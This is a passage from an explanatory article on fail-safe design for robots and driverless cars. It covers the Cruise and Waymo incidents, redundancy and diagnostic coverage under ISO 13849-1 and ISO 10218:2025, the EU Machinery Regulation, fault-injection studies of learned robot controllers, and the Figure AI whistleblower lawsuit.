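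Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The change seems right, but staying still is not the right rule for every crash. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing, or next to a fire, may need to move even if it is unsure what it has hit.

Regulators could also have learned about the mistake sooner. Quinn Emanuel found in its review that more than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. According to Cruise's summary of the review, staff played, or tried to play, a full video for officials but did not point out the dragging. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

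### Waymo's cars and the dark traffic signals

A stop that is safe for one car can be a problem when hundreds of cars stop at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses. Many traffic signals went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or near the junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

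At a dark traffic light, a car's map shows a working signal but its cameras detect no lit lamp. The bulb may have failed, something may be blocking the view, or the whole district may have lost power. Waymo later said that it had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but that a car might also request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced so many requests in a short time that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

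The designers assumed that a car was safe standing still until a person answered. That works for one broken signal, since the wait is short and other traffic can get round the car. The power cut produced the conflict at many junctions, delayed the answers and turned off the signals that would have helped other drivers cope with the blockage.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If a power cut generates 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and a car that joins it after 20 minutes will wait ten minutes. Doubling the staff would solve the problem in this example, but the company would be paying ten extra people who had nothing to do on most days.

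Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is a better remedy than extra staff because it gives each car evidence it can't gather alone. One dark signal might be a camera fault, but when dozens of cars report dark signals in the same district, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. The cars still need a fallback in case the network carrying this information also fails.

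*Wired* reported that in an earlier Cruise stoppage, in June 2022, nearly 60 cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. Agility's robot fell when it lost contact with its safety controller, while the Cruise cars stood still and blocked traffic. In both cases, the designers needed a fallback that worked without the lost connection.

### Keeping enough equipment working

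Degraded operation means continuing with reduced performance after a failure. Suppose the warehouse robot's lidar and camera have failed, and its only working sensor is an ultrasonic one that is reliable out to half a metre. The robot can still move away from a fire exit if it drives slowly enough to stop within that distance. With braking at 1.5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, its maximum speed is about 0.96 metres per second, and a careful designer would choose something lower. The mode also needs a time limit or a single permitted destination, because otherwise a robot that can still do its job slowly may stay in service for weeks.

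A fail-operational machine, which has to keep working after a failure, needs more hardware than one that only has to stop. Two processors are enough for a machine that can halt when they disagree, but one that has to continue also needs a way to tell which processor is right. Designers can use three processors and take a majority vote, or use four in two pairs, each of which switches itself off when its members disagree. The spare channels also need their own power supplies and wiring, and perhaps their own motors, because a break in a shared cable would disable them all.

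Zheng and colleagues point out that highly automated cars have no human to take over, and that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle by detecting them and switching to a fallback. The fallback then has to work until the car reaches a safe place. The table shows the chance that a single remaining channel fails during that time, assuming an average of one failure per 10,000 hours.

| Machine | Time to reach a safe state | Chance that the last channel fails first |
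|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that has to kneel | 2 seconds | 1 in 18 million |
| Car that has to reach the roadside | 30 seconds | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Airliner that has to reach an airport | 3 hours | 1 in 3,300 |

The airliner needs another spare channel. If two channels remain, the chance that both fail within three hours is about one in 11 million, provided their failures are independent. But the airspeed channels on flight 447 did not fail independently, and a fourth identical probe might have frozen too.

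A humanoid has an easier option because it only has to keep working until it is on its knees. If kneeling takes 1 kilowatt for two seconds, it uses 2,000 joules, less than a thousandth of the energy in a 1-kilowatt-hour battery, so a small separate reserve could supply it. It is harder to ensure that at least one controller, the balance sensors and enough of the leg motors still work. Duplicating every motor would help, but it would also make the robot heavier and its falls more dangerous.

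### Planning for a failure that gives no warning

Some failures leave no time for a fallback. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that a robot choose its movements so that a sudden failure at any moment would do less harm. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a hallway could hold it on the side away from them.

Their planner looks for the sequence of robot states x₁ to x_T that minimises

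Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | F) × S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the cost of moving from one state to the next. The rest is the expected harm if a failure F happens at time t. The index j covers the parts of the robot that could cause harm, which are its body, the object it carries and anything inside that object. The index i covers the people and things around it. P is the probability that part rⱼ harms thing eᵢ if the failure happens, and S is the severity of that harm. The weight w sets how heavily the planner counts harm relative to efficient movement.

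To estimate P, the software draws a box around the carried object and one around each nearby object, then measures how much the two boxes overlap, seen from above. It divides the overlap by the area of each box and takes the larger result. If the nearby object is higher than the carried one, it sets P to zero. Suppose a robot carries a crate with a footprint of 0.04 square metres, and 0.01 square metres of it is above a laptop that covers 0.08 square metres. The two fractions are 0.25 and 0.125, so P is 0.25. If the laptop has a severity of 10, that moment adds 2.5 to the harm term.

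The formula leaves out the probability of failure because the researchers treat failures as inevitable and undetectable. Whoever chooses w has to account for that probability. A robot that drops one object in a hundred should take longer detours than one that drops one in a million, but the formula gives both the same path if they have the same w.

To test such plans, Nguyen and colleagues built FailBench, a set of household scenes, robots and planning programs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its failure injector can shut down or loosen a joint, add noise or drift to a sensor, or make a gripper fail. The simulator then records what the robot or its load touches and with how much force. The researchers list many other failures, including a complete loss of power, and plan to support more of them.

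Their experiment covered only dropped objects. A simulated Franka Panda arm moved an object from one table to another along one of four paths. Some nearby objects had a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2. The researchers ran each path 60 times with a 25 percent chance of a drop at a random moment, and compared the resulting harm with the predicted harm. They set w to 1.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Observed harm |
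|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The model correctly predicted which paths were best and worst. It predicted almost equal harm on paths 1 and 3, but the observed harm was about eight times as high on path 1. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, because the object fell in only about 15 of the 60 runs. The model also leaves out what happens after the object falls, when it can bounce or roll into something else.

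Path 2 has the lowest total cost, and the paper describes it as the best balance. That is hard to accept, because path 2 caused 14 times as much observed harm as path 3 and saved only 6 percent of the movement cost. A small increase in w would also change the choice. By the paper's predictions, path 3 has the lowest total cost once w exceeds about 1.2, and path 4 does once w exceeds about 4.7. In this test, a planner with w set to 2 would have avoided most of the harm with very little extra movement.

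A real robot would also have to identify every nearby object and estimate how badly a falling load could damage it. The researchers suggest that a model trained on images and text could do this from camera images, but the plan would then depend on the same kind of perception that caused the earlier conflicts.

The idea may be more useful for a robot's own fall than for a dropped cup, because the planner needs fewer details to account for a fall. The 1.7-metre humanoid could hit anyone standing within about 1.7 metres of its feet, whatever they were carrying. It cannot stay that far from a person while passing them in a two-metre-wide aisle, so its planner would have to make it wait at the end of the aisle until the person left.

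## How fail-safe behaviour is specified, measured and tested

The claim that a warehouse robot fails safe is too vague to test on its own. The robot's designers can make the claim testable by listing each failure they have considered, the hazard it creates, the response that would keep people safe, and the time available for that response.

The time limit depends on speed and distance. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second only while it has at least 1.2 metres of confirmed clear floor ahead. It needs 0.75 metres to brake, which leaves 0.45 metres, or 0.3 seconds, for detecting a failure and applying the brakes. If the controller waits for three missing lidar scans at 20 scans a second, it uses half of that time before it declares a fault.

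| Failure | Hazard | Required response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lidar stops sending data | The robot drives into someone it can't detect | Controlled stop | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds |
| The controller crashes | The wheels keep turning | The motor relays open and the brakes close | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds |
| One of two motor relays welds shut | Only one relay can still cut the power | No driving until a technician repairs it | By the next start-up |
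| The camera and lidar disagree about a person | The robot hits the person | Slow approach that stops short of the person's possible position | Before the robot is too close to stop |

A test engineer can check each row of this table, but it is harder to be sure that no row is missing. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) used a list of key words to ask how each function of a part-sorting robot could go wrong. They added a checklist of things a robot might meet outside its task, such as glass walkways, tablecloths and children who climb on it. The analysis produced 22 safety rules, 7 of which came from the checklist, including rules about wet floors and unexpected changes in the robot's weight. The researchers accept that no available method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

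### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

Engineers classify hardware failures by their effect on the safety function, which in this example is cutting power to the motors. A relay that sticks open is a safe failure because it only stops the robot needlessly. A relay that welds shut is a dangerous failure because it can no longer cut the power. The dangerous failure is classed as detected if an automatic test finds the weld, and as undetected if nothing does. With an undetected weld, the robot appears to work normally until someone needs it to stop.

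Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous detected failures and λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. Suppose the robot's stopping circuit has 2 dangerous failures per million hours and its tests detect 90 percent of them. Then λ_DU is 0.2 failures per million hours.

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions into five performance levels (PL) from a to e. Each level has a range of dangerous failure rates.

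| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

A rate of 0.2 is in the range for level d. Without the tests, the rate would be 2, which is in the range for level c.

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have about 0.8 undetected failures a year. If technicians test every circuit by hand once a year, each failure lasts six months on average. At any moment, an average of 0.4 robots in the fleet would be unable to cut their own motor power. The fleet would also have about seven detected failures a year, which are harmless only if each robot reaches a safe state in time.

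The 90 percent is usually an estimate too. Designers often take the figure from a table in ISO 13849-1 that lists typical coverage values for different kinds of test. If the tests caught only 40 percent of dangerous failures, the undetected rate would be 1.2 per million hours and the circuit would fall outside the range for level d.

### Why a rate of 0.2 doesn't earn level d

Another designer might use one very reliable relay with no automatic test. Even if the manufacturer's data showed the same rate of 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours, this circuit would not qualify for level d under ISO 13849-1.

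A rate of 0.2 failures per million hours corresponds to a mean time to dangerous failure of about 570 years. For a single channel like this one, the standard caps that time at 100 years, which is 1.14 failures per million hours, or level c. The cap is sensible because the 570-year figure comes from testing many relays for a short time, which reveals little about how they wear out.

The standard also sorts circuits into categories by their structure and by what happens after a fault.

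| Category | Structure | Effect of one fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel that follows basic engineering principles | Can disable the safety function |
| 1 | One channel built from well-tried components | Can disable it, but the fault is less likely |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | Can disable it until the next test |
| 3 | Usually two channels | Doesn't disable it, but undetected faults can build up |
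| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough monitoring | Doesn't disable it, and neither does a build-up of faults |

The circuit with 90 percent coverage could reach level d in category 2, usually on the condition that the test runs at least 100 times as often as the robot needs the safety function. If the robot has to cut its motor power 20 times a day, the test has to run at least 2,000 times a day, or about every 43 seconds. A test that runs only at start-up would not qualify, however many faults it found.

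The designer also has to take precautions against common-cause failures, show that the parts can withstand heat and vibration, and follow a controlled process for writing and checking the software. Software needs its own process because it doesn't wear out. A programming error is present in every copy from the start, and counting hardware failures won't reveal it.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires of industrial robots

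ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and the complete installation in Part 2. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d with category 3 for safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and sets a separate default level for each safety function.

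The default in Part 2 is level d for a protective stop, which a safety device triggers, and for the function that limits a robot to 250 millimetres per second. An emergency stop needs only level c, because it depends on someone reaching the button in time and so should only back up the automatic protections. A designer can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

By contrast, *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, describes level d with category 3 as still one of three acceptable minimums. The other two use SIL, a comparable grading system. One is SIL 2 with a design that tolerates a single hardware fault, and the other is SIL 2 with fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. The example circuit's rate of 0.2 would meet that limit.

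The two accounts may differ because they emphasise different parts of the standard. IDEC, a supplier of safety equipment, lists Part 1's annex on safety-function performance as normative, which means it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard. IBF's article mainly discusses Part 2, where the annex is only informative. A robot manufacturer may therefore have less freedom than the company that installs the robot.

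Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 1 also creates a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only level b. IBF Solutions explains that the new edition also requires a safe "normal stop", for example at the end of a shift. This stop must not accidentally drop the load, and should discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Part 2 now limits contact force and pressure for robots that may touch people.

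ISO's *Robotics* (2025) says that Part 1 doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public. Part 1 therefore doesn't cover a humanoid for the home, and neither will ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they have to comply with the law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The Regulation's requirements for control systems are in point 1.2.1 of Annex III.

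Under that point, hardware or logic faults, foreseeable human error, a lost wireless connection and foreseeable malicious attacks must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. The wording allows responses to a fault other than stopping. For example, a humanoid that loses its connection could kneel, provided that kneeling is safe.

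The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space and allow them to be corrected at any time. The systems must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep those data for a year. For the warehouse robot, these data could show whether the camera had reported a person before a collision.

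These requirements describe results but don't give failure rates. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, because a machine that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The EU listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive, which the Regulation will replace about four and a half months later.

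IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes an amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026, that exempts machinery from direct application of the EU's AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add the Act's high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has equivalent standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show compliance. For up to 18 months after January 2027, though, AI-controlled machines may be subject to the general requirements in point 1.2.1 but not the more detailed ones for AI.

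Industry groups wanted other parts of the Regulation to start later. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warned that companies might interpret some of the requirements differently. IBF Solutions reports that the industry wanted to postpone two requirements until 11 December 2027. One covers protection against corruption of software and data, and the other, point 1.2.1(f), requires a log of interventions and safety-software updates. IBF's list of amendments up to late July 2026 includes no such delay.

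Some AI systems will also need approval from an independent body. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* identifies two triggers: using machine learning to perform a safety function, and self-evolving behaviour. Intertek, a testing company, argues that a model whose parameters never change after training may still count as self-evolving if it responds flexibly to new inputs. That seems too broad, since it would cover almost any trained model, and Intertek has a commercial interest in more testing. But a manufacturer whose robot relies on trained camera software to detect people should plan for certification, because that software performs a safety function.

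### Fault injection

Dangerous hardware failures are too rare for engineers to wait for them. To show with 95 percent confidence that a circuit has no more than 0.2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, the fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run for nearly four years without such a failure. To test faster, engineers use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault, such as a cut cable, a corrupted number or a frozen image, and measure how the machine responds.

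Fault injection is particularly useful for checking diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the robot detects. If the robot detects all 29 randomly chosen dangerous faults, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its coverage is at least 90 percent. Showing 99 percent coverage with the same confidence takes 299 faults with no misses. The faults have to represent those that occur in use, so repeating a single fault, such as a cut cable, would show very little about coverage.

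Woodman and colleagues injected faults into a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled service robot. The robot had to collect parts and put them on one of two conveyors. A separate safety layer checked the rules and could block individual movements, such as driving forward, while still letting the robot back away.

In one test, the researchers made the main controller request forward movement 72 seconds into the task, when the robot was already at a table. The safety layer blocked the request, and the robot did not hit the table. This shows that the safety layer can prevent at least one kind of dangerous controller error from causing harm.

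The researchers then tested an ultrasonic distance sensor. The software took several samples, used their median as the distance and calculated a confidence level from how much they varied. Two false readings 50 milliseconds apart pushed the confidence below the required 0.7, which triggered the rule that stops forward movement. When the researchers made the sensor fail completely, the software returned a special error value far below the limit.

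The rule printed in the paper stops forward movement only if the distance is under 200 millimetres and the confidence is at least 0.7, so a failed sensor would leave the robot free to drive, as a broken wire would in Hadaway's power-saving circuit. The accompanying text says the robot should stop if either the distance or the confidence is too low. The reported results match the text, so this may be only a printing mistake, but fault injection can reveal mistakes of this sort in real software.

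The tests did not include a frozen sensor. The confidence formula is

c = 2r − σ/n

where r is the required confidence, σ is the standard deviation of the samples and n is their number. A sensor stuck at 900 millimetres returns identical samples, so σ is zero and the confidence is as high as it can be. The software would trust a frozen reading more than a healthy one with normal noise. Engineers could fix this by checking whether the distance changes as the robot moves.

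Woodman and colleagues also timed the rule for detecting people. Over 20 trials, the safety layer took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the robot's movement after a person stood in front of it. At its top speed of 0.15 metres per second, the robot would travel about 3 centimetres in that time, so the researchers reasonably considered the risk low. The warehouse robot would travel 33 centimetres in the same time.

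An average response time doesn't show that a robot always meets its time limit. The paper elsewhere gives the safety layer's delay as under 0.5 seconds. If the warehouse robot used the same system and sometimes took nearly that long, it would meet its 0.3-second limit on average but exceed it in some cases. The test report should give the slowest response and the conditions that caused it.

### Injecting faults into learned controllers

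To find out how a learned controller handles a broken joint, engineers have to cause the fault and observe what the controller does, because it has no list of rules they can read.

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, tested the effect of locking one joint of a simulated seven-joint arm. The model π0.5 completed 96.6 percent of its tasks with a healthy arm, but an average of only 48.4 percent with one joint locked. The result depended heavily on which joint was locked. The model still completed 86.9 percent of its tasks when one of the joints near the gripper was locked, but it completed none when the joint that mainly controls vertical movement was locked.

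A locked joint can make a task physically impossible, so the researchers also tested stiff joints, which can still reach every position. With joint friction at 150 times its normal setting, π0.5's average success was 61.4 percent. The arm moved differently than it had in the model's training, and the errors added up. In another test, the researchers unlocked the joint partway through a task. The longer it had been locked, the less often the model recovered.

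Giving conventional control software exact information about which joint had locked did not raise success, which fell slightly to 46.8 percent. Jo and colleagues then trained an add-on called J-PARC, which uses recent joint movements to estimate whether a joint is faulty and which one, and then adjusts the model's commands. It raised average success with a locked joint to 55.2 percent and did not reduce success with a healthy arm.

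These figures measure whether the robot finished its task, which is a poor test of fail-safe behaviour. An arm that detects a locked joint and stops has failed its task but may have done what it should. The results don't show how many failures ended with the arm safely at rest and how many ended with it pushing against something. J-PARC's fault estimate might be more useful for deciding when to stop and call a technician than for keeping a damaged arm working.

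Camera-fault experiments by Suh and colleagues show that measuring only task success can miss unsafe behaviour. When a real robot arm's scene-camera image was black, the arm touched something other than its target in two of its nine successful trials. In simulation, replacing the black image's data with an average of normal images raised the π0.5 model's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but also doubled the share of runs in which the arm displaced another object, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent.

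The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5 never completed the task, but it succeeded in 69.3 percent of runs when the camera froze after the gripper had closed. A late fault can also make the robot drop an object. When the wrist image went black while the robot was holding one, GR00T dropped it in 6.7 percent of runs, or 42.7 percent if the model had been trained without the robot's own position readings. A test plan therefore has to repeat each fault at several points in a task and record contacts, forces and drops as well as successes.

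Training on faults can help, but it may reduce one hazard while increasing another. Suh and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on data in which one camera's image was black in a fifth of the samples. This raised the success rate when the scene camera froze from 2.7 to 53 percent, although the training had included no frozen images. In a version without position readings, similar training for the wrist camera made the joints exceed their speed limits less often when that camera froze, but the arm spent more time touching things it shouldn't.

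### When every component works

All the failure rates in ISO 13849-1 are for parts that break. The warehouse robot's perception software can miss a person even when nothing is broken, and this will happen far more often than a hardware failure.

With the error rates used earlier, the camera misses 5 percent of people and the lidar misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person 0.5 percent of the time. A robot that meets ten people a day would miss one about every 20 days, while its stopping circuit would have an undetected dangerous failure about once in 570 years. The robot could have a level d circuit and still be unsafe, because even a working circuit does not stop the robot unless the software sends a stop command.

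Carmakers met this problem before most robot makers. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It addresses hazards that arise when a function isn't good enough for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. The Uber crash in Tempe shows why both are necessary, since the driving system reported no sensor failures.

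ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the designers know about them. The designers first measure how the system performs under each known triggering condition, such as glare or a glass door, then improve the system or restrict where it can operate. For the warehouse robot, they might add an ultrasonic sensor or keep the robot out of aisles with glass doors. They also test in varied, realistic conditions to find hazards they hadn't thought of, and keep monitoring the system after release.

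The amount of testing depends on how rare the misses have to be. A robot needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more than one person in 1,000. For one in a million, it needs 3 million encounters, which would take 300 days for a fleet of 1,000 robots that each meet ten people a day. Three thousand video frames of the same worker don't count as 3,000 encounters, and a software update may require the testing to start again.

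Engineers can also estimate how often robots will meet conditions nobody has seen before. If 12 unusual conditions each occurred only once in 10,000 encounters, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next encounter involves a new condition at about 12 in 10,000. A fleet that meets 10,000 people a day would therefore come across about a dozen new conditions on its first day, though not all of them would be dangerous.

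Newer documents address machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, extends safety work to the data used to train and test a model. Missing examples can then count as a safety defect, as when a training set contains no crouching fruit pickers. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can cover it. For the most difficult class, no known set of methods provides enough assurance. A designer could still use such a model to plan a robot's route and make a simpler system responsible for stopping the robot.

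None of these documents gives an accepted failure rate for recognising a person, comparable to the one for a relay. That is reasonable, because a camera model's error rate depends on the lighting, the clothes people wear and where they stand, so a rate measured in one warehouse may be badly wrong in another.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A safety specification also depends on the company following it. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that the company dismissed several of his proposals to reduce risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

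Gruendel alleges he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says he prepared a safety plan for an investor presentation and that the company "gutted" it in the month it closed a major funding round, according to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*.

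Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. No ruling appears to have been reported by early October 2026, so his claims remain unproven.

The court may decide the case on why Gruendel lost his job, without deciding whether the robots are safe. Measurements would be better evidence of their safety. Figure or an independent laboratory could inject the faults most likely to cause an uncontrolled arm movement, record the force and pressure of the impact, and compare them with limits for human contact such as those in ISO 10218-2. Those limits are for industrial robots, but they are relevant to home robots because the same impact to the head would be as harmful in a home as in a factory.
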